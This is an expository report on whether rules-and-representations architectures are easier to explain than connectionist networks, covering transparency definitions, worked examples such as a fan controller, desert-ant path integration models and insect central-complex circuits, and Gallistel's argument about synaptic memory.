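# Are rules-and-representations architectures easier to explain than connectionist networks?

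## The claim and what "transparent" means

A rules-and-representations architecture applies explicit rules to stored symbols. Cognitive scientists also call such systems classical or symbolic, and an ordinary computer program is the most familiar example. A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and the weights are usually learned. Today's large language models are connectionist networks.

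Since the 1980s, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over which architecture better describes minds and brains. Part of the argument is about what is actually in the brain, and part is about explanation. Suppose a set of rules and a network produce the same behaviour. Whether the rules give people a better understanding of why it happens, as they intuitively seem to, depends a good deal on what "understanding" has to include, and writers on the subject have meant several different things by it.

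### A rule and a unit

Take a fan that should come on when a room gets too warm. A classical controller keeps the number 25 in a memory cell called LIMIT and follows one written rule:

IF temperature > LIMIT THEN switch the fan on.

At each reading the controller fetches the number from the cell, compares it with the temperature and acts. The number in the cell is a symbol in the sense the psychologist C. R. Gallistel uses in *Learning and Representation* (2017): a physical state that carries information forward in time in a form that computations can use. The cell is a small read/write memory, where the controller can store a value and later fetch it unchanged. Writing 23 into the cell makes the fan start at 23 degrees. A second rule can use the same number for another purpose, such as sounding an alarm at ten degrees above LIMIT.

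A connectionist controller can do a similar job with a single unit. The unit has two inputs, the temperature *T* in degrees and the humidity *H* in percent. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches the fan on if the sum passes a threshold:

0.03 × *T* + 0.005 × *H* > 1.

At 28 degrees and 60 percent humidity, the sum is 0.84 + 0.30 = 1.14, and the fan runs. At 22 degrees and 40 percent, it is 0.66 + 0.20 = 0.86, and the fan stays off. We can calculate that the fan starts above 25 degrees when the humidity is 50 percent, and above 20 degrees when it is 80 percent. But the unit doesn't store the number 25, and no other part of a network could retrieve it from the unit. Doubling both weights and the threshold would change every number in the unit, but the fan would still run under the same conditions.

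The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, was roughly this sort of unit. Modern networks stack many such units in layers, and a training procedure sets the weights through many small corrections. Their representations are usually distributed, meaning that a pattern over many units stands for something and each unit takes part in many patterns.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the written rule ignores humidity. A classical controller that included humidity might well use the same inequality, with the weights stored as symbols. At this size the two designs hardly differ, and both are easy to explain. The disagreement is about what happens as the designs get larger and whether a brain contains anything like the cell called LIMIT.

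### From a claim about brains to a claim about explanation

Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Memory*, sets out two accounts of learning. In the first, experience rewires a plastic brain to suit its surroundings better, and the brain has the architecture of a neural network. In the second, learning extracts information about the world, and memory carries it forward for use in later behaviour. The brain then has the architecture of a Turing machine, the abstract computer with a readable and writable tape that Alan Turing described in 1936. Gallistel defends the second account, mainly with evidence from animal navigation. He objects to the first that nobody could work back from the strength of a synapse (a junction between neurons) to the experience that set it.

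The argument relies on the idea that a fact, unlike a bare association, supports inferences. Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, imagines telling someone who ignores popular culture that "JA" and "BP" are associated in some people's minds. The listener can infer nothing from this, since JA might be a town near BP or a solvent for it. If told instead that JA is the former wife of BP, the listener can infer a good deal, including that JA is not a town. On this view, a memory made only of associations contains nothing that a computation can use.

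Gallistel shares this concern with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose "language of thought" hypothesis holds that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols. Critics have long objected that neuroscientists have found no physical symbols in the brain. Gallistel (2018), in *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind*, concedes that this objection succeeds if memory consists of lasting changes in synapses, so the dispute depends on the nature of memory.

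None of this is yet a claim about transparency. Gallistel does use the word "transparently" in *Learning and Representation*, but for a different point, and one that is awkward for the classical side: computing representations seems to need an architecture that does not transparently fit what biologists know about neural mechanisms. The claim about explanation is a reconstruction, and it goes roughly like this:

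1. Learned behaviour depends on facts that the animal picked up earlier, such as distances and durations.
2. To use such a fact later, a brain needs a memory whose states stand for the fact and from which computations can fetch it.
3. Networks of weighted connections, as neuroscientists usually model them, have no such memory.
4. So an explanation that names the stored facts and the operations on them shows why the animal does what it does, and an explanation in terms of weights does not.

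The first three steps are Gallistel's. The fourth is the reconstruction, and it doesn't follow from the others without a further premise, because step 3 is about what a network's own computations can access and step 4 is about what a person can understand. The fan unit is easy to understand even though it has no fetchable memory, and a computer with flawless memory can run a program that nobody understands.

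Step 3 has critics too. The blog post *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a response to Gallistel and A. P. King's book, accepts that a brain needs read/write memory. But it calls the book's main argument unsound because connection strengths might themselves serve as such a long-term memory, a possibility that Gallistel and King also raise. If so, a brain could be a network and still have read/write memory.

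The psychologist Christopher Green made the complaint about explanation openly. He objected that a network may have thousands of connections, and that neither its units nor its connections correspond to anything in the way that the variables and rules of older models did. (Michael McCloskey had raised a related doubt about whether networks count as theories at all.) Goldsmith (1998) replied that Green seems to expect a "transparent isomorphism", a direct match between single elements of the model and the cognitive phenomena. Green and Goldsmith could agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it explains anything, because they have different standards for explanation.

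### What "transparent" can mean

Computer scientists had the same problem. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called simple linear models interpretable and deep networks uninterpretable without defining the term. Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency.

Simulatability applies to a model as a whole. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. "Reasonable" is vague, but human patience varies by only a few orders of magnitude, far less than models do. Lipton also noticed that a large model can take few steps to run. A decision tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions before each answer can have 2²⁰ endpoints, over a million, so nobody could take in the whole tree even though one run takes only twenty steps. Lipton therefore denied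 that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable, since a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact network. This rules out the simplest version of the claim, that rules are clearer just because they are rules.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, whether an input, a parameter or a calculation, to have its own intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned against trusting such explanations too quickly, because a weight can seem meaningful on its own when its meaning depends on the other inputs in the model. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

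Algorithmic transparency, Lipton's third kind, concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

Researchers still use this scheme, though its terms have shifted in meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, but it takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical route from input to output is open to scrutiny. That is a different property from Lipton's, and every network with published weights has it. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three kinds, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This seems wrong, at least on Lipton's definitions, because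 a trained network of five units is small enough to work through by hand, yet its individual weights may mean nothing anyone can put into words.

Simulatability and decomposability are harder to measure than to define. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that no agreed protocol exists for measuring either. In its survey, people saw formulas and answered multiple-choice questions about the output, and the score was the number of correct answers. The decomposability questions were about how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. An earlier study it cites measured the error in people's estimates of a linear model's output. These are sensible proxies, but they test small formulas, so a high score is weak evidence that people could understand a system with a thousand parts.

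The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel argues that a system can have any of the three without the others. Climate models can lose functional transparency when programmers add local fixes that work but have no principled basis, so that the algorithm that runs is no longer the one on paper. Run transparency can require more than reading the program, which would not reveal, for example, that cosmic rays had flipped bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope.

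Creel also raises a good objection to simulatability. One path from input to output may be easy to follow even when the rest of the system is not. A model would hardly count as transparent if the only path anyone could trace was the one that immediately printed an error message. Requiring a person to trace every path doesn't help much, because they can't tell whether they have covered them all without already knowing how the parts fit together. For deep networks, even that knowledge isn't enough. With the weights in hand, a person could in principle trace the response of thousands of units to a picture and predict the label, but still not know why the network succeeded or how much each unit contributed, so in Creel's terms the network would lack functional transparency.

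Gallistel (2017), in *The Coding Question*, asks for something that neither list contains, a code that can be read back. He wants scientists to be able to infer an animal's past experience from the physical trace of a memory as readily as geneticists read DNA. This requires more than a correlation. Neuroscientists often report that a pattern of firing "encodes" an experience because the pattern appears when the experience does. Gallistel objects that the same pattern often appears for other things too, and that nobody has a code book for working out in advance which pattern a new fact would produce. In a real code, the mapping runs both ways. A reader who knows binary notation can turn 25 into 11001 and 11001 back into 25, and can do the same with numbers they have never seen before.

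A stored value could be read by a scientist who has the code book, or by the system's own machinery, which has to fetch the value and compute with it. Gallistel wants both, but only the scientist's ability to read it bears on transparency to people.

How transparent a system is also depends on who is trying to understand it. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points out that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of the people who face it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, places systems on a spectrum from black box to transparent. Its *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* says that a system can be technically open to inspection but so complex that it is no more transparent than a black box.

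### Four tests

Lipton concluded that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition. The definitions above reduce to four tests, three of which apply to a system and one to an explanation of it.

1. **Decodability**: from a state of the system, one can work out what it stands for. The cell called LIMIT passes, since 11001 is 25. In the fan unit the output passes (on means "too warm"), but no state of the unit stands for the limit.
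2. **Simulatability**: a person can follow the steps from input to output in reasonable time. Both fans pass.
3. **Decomposability**: each part has a meaning of its own and can be understood or changed separately. Writing 23 into LIMIT moves the starting point by two degrees and does nothing else. Raising the unit's temperature weight from 0.03 to 0.04 lowers the starting point by 6.25 degrees at 50 percent humidity and by 5 degrees at 80 percent. The weight does have a meaning, roughly how much temperature counts, but it is harder to change one thing at a time.
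4. **Faithfulness**: the explanation describes what actually produces the behaviour, and doesn't merely match it. "The fan comes on above 25 degrees" matches the unit perfectly in a room where the humidity never leaves 50 percent. It is false as an account of the unit, and the first muggy day will show it.

Faithfulness needs a separate test because so many explanations of networks come from outside the network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) says that an "explanation" usually means a separate model meant to reproduce most of what the black box does. Such a model can be simple and readable but wrong about the mechanism. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and another, trained on human players' explanations, gave reasons for them. The reasons sounded plausible but may have had nothing to do with the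 moves. Lipton adds that the processes by which humans make decisions and explain them may also be distinct.

This report does not test two of the properties above. Algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense concerns training, and hand-written rules are not trained, so a test for it would decide the comparison in advance. Run transparency matters to engineers, but hardware faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, affect both architectures, so testing for it would not help compare them. The faithfulness test covers Creel's functional transparency, because a faithful explanation must describe the algorithm that actually runs.

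The same system can pass one test and fail another. A system of ten thousand plainly worded rules might pass on decodability but fail badly on simulatability, and it might also fail on decomposability if the rules interact. So there may be no single answer to which architecture is clearer.

### A clear model can be false

A model of a mind can also be easy to understand without being accurate. Someone who writes rules to describe how people add, or how ants walk home, will usually understand those rules, but this is no evidence that people or ants follow them.

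In a well-known example from neuroscience, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published a simple method in 1986 for estimating arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. Each neuron counts as a vote for one direction, weighted by how strongly it fires, and the sum of the votes gives the predicted movement. Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* discusses a 2021 paper by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who calls such models "highly intelligible, representationally inaccurate but surprisingly useful". Later researchers trained a recurrent network for the same job, and it predicts well. Chirimuuta calls models of this kind opaque and concludes that neuroscience faces a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding.

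Crook and Kästner grant that there may be such a trade-off for single models, but deny that it carries over to science as a whole. They argue that understanding a model is different from using it to understand a phenomenon. A person who understands a phenomenon can predict it roughly without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and say how to intervene on it. A complicated network might help with all of that after enough analysis. They also distinguish two reasons why networks are opaque. The first is that training produces a network without an explanation of it, which careful study might later provide. The second is that the explanation might be too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. Chirimuuta thinks the second reason is enough to sustain the trade-off. This worry is fair, and it also applies to any sufficiently complicated system of rules.

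If rules-and-representations models of the mind are clear because people wrote them, their clarity is a property of the models. Step 4 of the reconstructed claim holds only if the animal itself also works by stored symbols and rules, and people could follow them. The gap between the model and the thing to be explained is narrower for an artificial network, because the network is itself the thing to be explained and researchers can inspect and alter every weight, but explanations of it can still misrepresent how it works.

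The vision scientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) offered a standard way to sort such disputes by distinguishing three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. The first states what the system computes and why, such as keeping a room from overheating. The second gives the representation and the algorithm, such as comparing a reading with a stored limit. The third describes the hardware that does the work. Creel likens functional transparency to Marr's second level and run transparency to the third. A classical account and a connectionist account of the same behaviour compete only if both are offered as the algorithm. A network might instead be the implementation of a set of rules, meaning the lower-level machinery that carries them out, and then both accounts could be true at different levels.

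This report applies the four tests to the claim in nine cases. The first is the desert ant's walk home, Gallistel's best example of a stored quantity at work. The second is a learned time interval that seems to be stored in single cells of the cerebellum, where reading a memory back can be studied in the laboratory. The third is reading words aloud, which rule-based and network models have competed for decades to explain. The fourth is a single program written both as rules and as a network, so that the architecture changes while the behaviour stays the same. The fifth compares how hard it is to answer "why this output?" for rule sets, decision trees and networks, which helps to separate the effect of architecture from the effect of size. The sixth and seventh are machines that followed explicit rules, and so should be easier to explain if the claim is right, but were hard to explain anyway.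 The last two are networks, which should be harder to explain if the claim is right. One is a small network that learned modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces), where researchers could check an explanation closely against the weights. The other is a large language model doing addition, a task that a pocket calculator does by rule.

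## How the desert ant finds its way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* forage alone on hot, bare ground such as the salt pans of Tunisia. An ant follows a winding course until it finds food, then runs almost straight back to its nest, even when no landmark shows where the nest is. Gallistel describes outings that lasted more than an hour and covered more than 1,200 metres. The ant finds its way back by dead reckoning, which biologists also call path integration. It keeps track of how far and in which direction it has moved, and gets its position from that.

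The best evidence comes from moving the ant. Rüdiger Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan, among others, caught ants at a feeding site and released them somewhere else. A displaced ant runs in the direction that would have taken it home from the food, for about the right distance, and then starts searching for the nest. It can't be following a scent or heading for something it sees, since neither would lead to that spot. It must be using information it gathered on the outward trip.

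Desert ants get their direction from the sky, mainly from the position of the sun and the pattern of polarised light around it. Because the sun moves, ants learn its daily course on short outings before they begin to forage. They measure distance by counting steps. Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues showed this in 2006 by attaching stilts to ants' legs at the food source. The ants took about as many steps as they would have without stilts, but each step was longer, so they ran past the nest. Ants with shortened legs stopped too early.

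### The account in symbols

In the symbolic account, the ant's brain holds two numbers, its distance east of the nest and its distance north of it. The procedure is short:

1. On leaving the nest, set both numbers to zero.
2. After each step, add the eastward part of the step to the first number and the northward part to the second.
3. At the food, reverse the sign of both numbers. The result is the home vector, an arrow from the food to the nest.

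Suppose an ant walks 40 metres north and then 30 metres east. The home vector is 40 metres south and 30 metres west, so its length is √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres. Its bearing, measured clockwise from north, is 180° + arctan(30/40), or about 217°. If an experimenter carries the ant 100 metres east, neither number changes because the ant takes no steps. It runs 50 metres at 217° and starts searching 100 metres east of the nest.

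In Gallistel's account, the ant also copies the current sum into another memory location when it finds food, which lets it return to the food on a later trip. The running sum keeps changing while the copy stays the same, as one would expect of a read/write memory.

The running sum must not shrink with time. If it did, as Gallistel points out, an ant that sat still would represent itself as getting closer to home. The direction would also be wrong, because the early parts of a journey would have longer to shrink. If the 40 metres north had shrunk to 20 by the time the ant had walked its 30 metres east, the home vector would be 36 metres long at a bearing of 236°, and the ant would end its run 20 metres north of the nest.

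### Gallistel and King against the networks

In chapter 14 of *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Gallistel and King argue that networks can do dead reckoning only with absurd inefficiency. Their example is a network that Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton published in 1997, which they take to represent a large class of models. In *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, Mole (2014) tries to answer their objections.

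The main part of the 1997 network is a sheet of cells, each of which represents a place. Neighbouring cells excite one another and inhibit the rest, so activity gathers into a single bump. Signals about speed and direction shift the bump across the sheet as the animal moves, and the bump's position represents the animal's.

Gallistel and King first object to the model's size. The sheet has about 45,000 cells, each connected to all the others, for over two billion connections, and it is only one of seven large arrays. An ant has a few hundred thousand neurons in total. The objection is fair for ants, but Samsonovich and McNaughton were modelling the rat hippocampus, where two billion connections are not absurd because a single cell can receive some 12,000 from others of its kind.

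They also object to two conveniences in the simulation. The model joins opposite edges of the sheet so that a bump can move past them, which treats the animal's world as a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The simulation also fixes the number of active cells at every step, which avoids the problem that inhibitory signals from thousands of cells would arrive at different times in real tissue. Gallistel and King call this "a god outside the machine", because no cell in the model sets the number. Their fourth objection is that nobody had shown that the network could work despite noise. This seems slightly harsh, since some of the 1997 simulations included random irregularities in the connections, though these stayed the same throughout a run.

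The last objection is the most important. Gallistel and King think that a network can hold a quantity only by sending it round a loop of neurons, and the loop then needs a gain of exactly 1, meaning that the signal returns at the same strength it started with. If the signal goes round ten times a second, then after ten seconds a gain of 0.99 shrinks the quantity to 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 of its original value, and a gain of 1.01 increases it to 1.01¹⁰⁰ = 2.7 times that value. (Mole's quotation of the passage misprints 1.01 as 1.0001.) To keep the value within ten percent over a twenty-minute walk, the gain would have to be right to about one part in 100,000, which nobody expects of neurons.

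The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a loop that stores a quantity as the strength of a signal. The 1997 network stores position as the place of a bump, and competition between cells keeps the bump's height roughly constant, so a small error in gain wouldn't shrink the stored value in this way. The bump is more likely to drift. Samsonovich and McNaughton showed a stable bump for about six seconds. In *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, Burak and Fiete (2009) confirm that errors built up quickly in the existing models of this family, then present a version that integrates accurately. In *Continuous Attractor Network Model for Conjunctive Position-by-Velocity Tuning of Grid Cells*, Si, Romani and Tsodyks (2014) describe another that still works after random changes to its connections. So Gallistel and King found a real weakness in the models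 of the time, but they were too quick to blame it on networks in general.

### A network without a map

Mole's own reply relies on a much smaller network, which Ulysses Bernardet, Sergi Bermúdez i Badia and Paul Verschure published in 2008. It contains no map of places, so it has no edges to worry about. It works like this:

1. Each of 36 heading cells stands for a compass direction, in steps of 10°. The cell nearest to the ant's current heading is active. One further cell fires faster as the ant speeds up.
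2. A second set of 36 cells combines these signals. The cell for the current heading fires at a rate proportional to the ant's speed.
3. Each cell in this second set connects to its own column of 100 memory cells. Whenever it fires, each memory cell in the column has a 5% chance of switching on. A cell that has switched on stays on.
4. When it is time to go home, another 36 cells add up the active cells in each column.
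5. A final 36 cells combine the totals. Each gets strong excitation from the total for its own direction, weaker excitation from nearby directions and inhibition from the far side of the compass. The most active cell gives the direction of the whole outward trip, and home is the opposite way.

If a cell in the second set fires once every five metres on the same walk, the 40 metres north produce eight firings, which switch on about 100 × (1 − 0.95⁸) = 34 cells in the north column. The 30 metres east produce six firings and switch on about 26 cells in the east column.

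Farquharson (2018), in *The Role of Analog Computation in Path Integrating Behaviour*, explains why the last step works. The connection weights approximate the cosine of the angle between two directions, and this cosine measures how much of a leg counts as progress in the other direction. The direction of greatest total progress is the direction of the trip. With exact cosine weights, the cell for 40° receives 34 × cos 40° + 26 × cos 50° = 42.8. Its neighbours at 30° and 50° receive 42.4 and 41.8. The cell for 40° wins, and the ant sets off at 220°, three degrees away from the correct answer. No cell has calculated a sine or a cosine, because the trigonometry is in the weights. (The published model uses a bell-shaped curve instead of a cosine. This is a little less accurate, but its designers thought it more realistic for neurons.)

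The network has 5,151 neurons and 5,187 connections, which would easily fit in an ant's brain. When Bernardet and colleagues gave it the recorded paths of real ants, it found the direction home with an error of around 20°, about the same as real ants.

Mole gives little attention to the model's limits. Mole says the number of active cells in a column is proportional to the distance walked, but on Mole's own description this holds only while the column is fairly empty. Forty firings switch on about 87 cells and eighty firings only about 98, so in the example above a leg of 400 metres would count for little more than one of 200. A longer range would require a lower chance of activation, and more cells to keep the counts reliable. The model also gives only a direction, whereas displaced ants get both the direction and the distance about right. Bernardet and colleagues note that the memory reflects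 the total distance travelled, but in the example that is 70 metres, and the nest is 50 metres away. The input to the winning cell might supply the distance to the nest, but they didn't develop that part of the model.

They also reported no tests with noise. Mole argues, plausibly but without a test, that a memory whose cells already switch on at random should tolerate some more randomness, and that the final step weighs each error against the whole walk.

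### Keeping the pattern for an hour

Mole admits that the model has a more serious problem. It depends on memory cells that stay active once switched on. Neurons can do this, but the review that Bernardet and colleagues cite in support describes firing that persists for hundreds of milliseconds to tens of seconds. An ant may be out for tens of minutes, so by the time it finds food, its memory of the first part of the walk would be gone.

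Mole's repair is to pass the pattern round a loop before it fades. This avoids the problem of the gain because the cells are either on or off. Suppose a signal loses a tenth of its strength on each trip round the loop, and a cell fires at full strength whenever its input exceeds one half. A signal of 1 comes back as 0.9, the cell fires, and the signal is 1 again, so the loss never accumulates. Digital computers tolerate imperfect components for the same reason. The repair seems sound in principle, but Mole describes it in words and did not simulate it.

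It also brings the network closer to what Gallistel wanted. Mole concedes that the model now contains something like a read/write memory, and that Gallistel and King were right that dead reckoning needs one. But Mole denies that neuroscientists must discover a new kind of mechanism to explain it. Mole limits this claim to the ant, and thinks that more sophisticated abilities may well need something that such networks lack.

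Farquharson goes further and accuses Gallistel of attacking a straw man. Gallistel and King ask how a change in a synapse could encode a number, and Farquharson answers that a connectionist doesn't need to encode one, because a network computes by resemblance. In an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, the sizes of the gears make the balls move as the planets do, though no gear contains a numeral. Similarly, a longer leg of the ant's walk turns on more cells in a column, and neighbouring directions have neighbouring columns. Farquharson calls this analog computation and says that Gallistel's argument applies only to digital computation.

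The charge is partly fair, since Gallistel and King did judge a whole approach largely by one model from 1997. But the requirement that the sum must not leak doesn't come from a preference for digital symbols, since an analog device such as an orrery would also go wrong if its gears slipped. Farquharson also claims that the Bernardet model solves the problem of corruption by avoiding loops. Mole is more careful on this point. Avoiding loops works for a walk lasting seconds, but a real ant needs Mole's repair or some other lasting store.

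### What the insect brain contains

When Mole wrote, the argument was mostly about which networks were possible. Researchers have since studied the brains of insects, mostly bees and flies, and found much of the machinery for navigation in the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain.

For *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain* (2017), Stone, Webb and colleagues recorded from single neurons in nocturnal rainforest bees while the bees watched simulated flight. They found that the central complex receives signals from compass neurons, which respond to polarised light, and from neurons that respond to the speed of the passing scene. They also used electron microscopy to identify cells that might do the integrating, and proposed a complete circuit with an identified type of neuron for each step.

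*Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes how the circuit works. On each side of the brain, heading appears as a wave of activity across eight columns with preferred directions 45° apart. Another set of cells accumulates the speed signal, adjusted by the heading wave. The resulting home vector is also a wave across the columns, and its peak marks a direction.

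Adding two such waves column by column is the same as adding two vectors. For the walk of 40 metres north and 30 metres east, in simplified form, the columns would hold these values:

| Column | After the north leg | Added by the east leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Northeast | 28.3 | 21.2 | 49.5 |
| East | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Southeast | −28.3 | 21.2 | −7.1 |
| South | −40 | 0 | −40 |
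| Southwest | −28.3 | −21.2 | −49.5 |
| West | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Northwest | 28.3 | −21.2 | 7.1 |

(Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so a real circuit would have to represent these values as differences from some resting level.) The north and east columns hold 40 and 30, the same numbers as in the symbolic account. The other six columns are redundant, but they let the circuit work with directions without converting anything.

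Work on fruit flies supports the general picture. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, found a signal in the central complex that tracks a fly's direction of travel relative to its surroundings, and showed that the region performs vector arithmetic. In 2024, two teams explained how flies steer. Both described neurons called PFL3 that combine information about where the fly is with information about its target, according to The Scientist's *A Neural Circuit That Helps Flies Stay on Course*. One team also found neurons that signal the goal.

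A 2026 study tested such goal neurons, called FC2, in fruit flies searching for food. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals How Fruit Flies Navigate Odor Plumes Using Directional Memory* (2026) describes how flies in a virtual reality arena followed the edge of an odour plume from memory. Flies normally turn back towards the plume after leaving it, but they stopped doing so when the researchers silenced the FC2 neurons, as Neuroscience News' *Fruit Flies Use Memory to Track Smells* reports. This result is better evidence of the neurons' role than a correlation between their firing and the flies' behaviour.

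Researchers can now also trace the inputs in connectomes, which are maps of every connection in a piece of nervous tissue. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* traces the fly's estimate of its own turning to a neuron that carries signals up from the nerve cord. This is not direct evidence about desert ants, but *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* finds that the head-direction cells have nearly the same shape in six insect species, so it would be surprising if the ant's compass worked very differently.

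The weak point is still the memory. An insect constantly updates its home vector as it moves but can also remember it for hours, and the usual accounts of short-term and long-term memory don't explain how one store could do both. Gallistel compares the firing of neurons to the lights on a phone's screen, which display what is in the phone's memory but don't store it. The waves in the central complex may likewise display the home vector without storing it.

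Researchers have also proposed mechanisms for the copying operation. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, added hypothetical parts to the bee circuit so that it could store vectors and recall them later, for instance to take a shortcut between two feeding places. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* reports that bumblebees have 15 to 20 neurons on each side of the brain with the anatomy such a store would need. The number of these neurons may limit how many places a bee can remember. If one of them connected to all eight columns, the strengths of its eight connections could hold a whole vector. That would be one way for synapses to encode a number, though nobody has yet read a vector out of a bee's synapses.

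### Why this circuit is readable

The central complex is a network of neurons, and researchers can interpret much of it. Its orderly structure explains this better than its small size does. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* describes a repeating pattern of 16 to 18 vertical columns crossed by several layers, so understanding one column helps a researcher understand the next.

This order makes the circuit easier to explain. If we replaced each of the eight totals in the table with a different random mixture of all eight, and adjusted the later connections to undo the mixing, the network would have just as many cells and steer just as well. Someone who recorded from all eight cells and knew the mixture could still recover the home vector. But no cell would stand for a direction any more, and a researcher who recorded from only one probably couldn't interpret its activity. The 1997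 network is partly like this, since each of its cells can take part in many different maps, and a researcher can learn little from a cell's firing without knowing which map is active.

Researchers could also recognise a wave across eight columns as a vector because they had described path integration as vector addition long before they recorded from these cells. Without such a theory, even an orderly circuit can be puzzling. *Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition* says that two types of cell largely explain the layout of the central complex, but that its function is "difficult to pin down".

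Whether the circuit is symbolic depends on the definition. The running sum counts as a symbol in Gallistel's sense, but the circuit is also connectionist and has no separate processor that reads instructions. The network seems best described as an implementation of vector addition. Adding to a single total doesn't make it an implementation of the full classical architecture, which can store many values and fetch any one of them on demand. The vector memories in bees, if they exist, would come closer to that.

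### The four tests

The symbolic account easily passes the decodability test, because 40 means 40 metres. The Bernardet network passes only roughly, because its cells switch on at random, so a count of 34 could come from a leg of 33 metres or one of 48. Neurons in living insects are harder to decode. The speed neurons in bees fire faster when the scene moves faster, but *Parallel motion vision pathways in the brain of a tropical bee* warns that they might be responding to how often light and dark stripes pass rather than to speed. This kind of ambiguity worries Gallistel when neuroscientists say that a cell "encodes" something.

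A person with a pencil can simulate the symbolic account or the eight columns, at least for a walk with only a few straight legs. Simulating the Bernardet network by hand takes longer, but each stage does one simple thing. Nobody could follow the two billion connections in the 1997 network, although it is easy to understand that the bump moves as the animal moves.

The ant's navigation must be decomposable into distance and direction to some extent, because stilts changed how far the ants ran but not which way they went. The models differ in what happens when a part fails. In the symbolic model, erasing the northward number sends the ant from the example due west, at 270° instead of 217°. Silencing the north column of the Bernardet network has the same effect. In the eight-column circuit, if the north column falls silent and the circuit adds up the other seven as arrows, the ant heads home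 at 225°, only eight degrees off. This third design is safer for the insect, but it makes it harder for a researcher to find out what a part does by removing it.

The symbolic account is weakest on faithfulness. It predicts where a displaced ant will search, and its central claim, that the animal adds up its movements, is very probably true. But Gallistel suggests that the ant probably stores the sum as two numbers, one for each axis, while the evidence from bees points to a wave across eight columns. The two-number version is the easiest to understand, but it probably isn't how insects do it. The model of Stone and colleagues is more faithful because it assigns each step to neurons that researchers have identified in the animal. It doesn't explain what holds the sum while an insect rests before going home, though Gallistel suspects that molecules inside the neurons do.

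## How a learned time interval is stored

An ant's running sum changes at every step, and the ant needs it only for the trip. Gallistel's central argument against networks is about facts that have to last longer, for days or years. Most neuroscientists think the brain stores these facts as changes in the strength of synapses. Gallistel argues that a synapse can't store a fact this way, however long the change lasts.

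### The argument against synapses

The argument has four steps:

1. A physical state carries a fact forward in time only if someone could, in principle, work out the fact from the state.
2. The strength of a learned association depends on many unrelated things at once. When a dog learns that a sound comes before food, they include the loudness of the sound, the taste of the food, the delay between the two, the number of pairings and the time from one pairing to the next.
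3. Many different histories therefore lead to the same strength, and nobody can run a many-to-one mapping backwards.
4. Even if a scientist could, the cell on the receiving side of the synapse couldn't. It gets only the product of the synapse's strength and the incoming signal, and it has no separate record of the signal.

A standard learning rule illustrates the third step. Let *V* be the strength of an association, starting at 0, and let each pairing move it a fraction *r* of the remaining distance to 1:

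new *V* = *V* + *r*(1 − *V*).

A louder sound or tastier food makes *r* larger. Three pairings at *r* = 0.2 raise the strength to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. A single pairing at *r* = 0.488 produces the same strength, so someone who measures 0.488 can't tell whether the dog had three weak pairings or one strong one. For the fourth step, suppose that ten impulses a second arrive at this synapse. The receiving cell gets an input of 4.88, but it would get the same input from a synapse half as strong with twice as many impulses.

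This holds for a single synapse, but suppose the sound also reaches a second synapse that learns half as fast. Its strength is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 after the three weak lessons and 0.244 after the single strong one. Anyone who knows the learning rule and both rates can therefore use the two synapses' strengths together to tell the two histories apart. The difference is small, and real synapses are noisy, so this may not be a practical way to store anything. Still, many weights together can store information that a single weight can't, and Gallistel's third step doesn't rule that out.

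The fourth step also has a gap. If a signal of 1 arrives at one synapse and nothing arrives at the others, the product equals that synapse's weight. A network that can send itself known signals can therefore read its own weights.

### Whether anything needs to read the weights

A connectionist might reply that a brain doesn't need to read its weights. The fan unit turns on at the right time without ever retrieving a weight, and a dog can salivate at a sound without knowing how many lessons it had.

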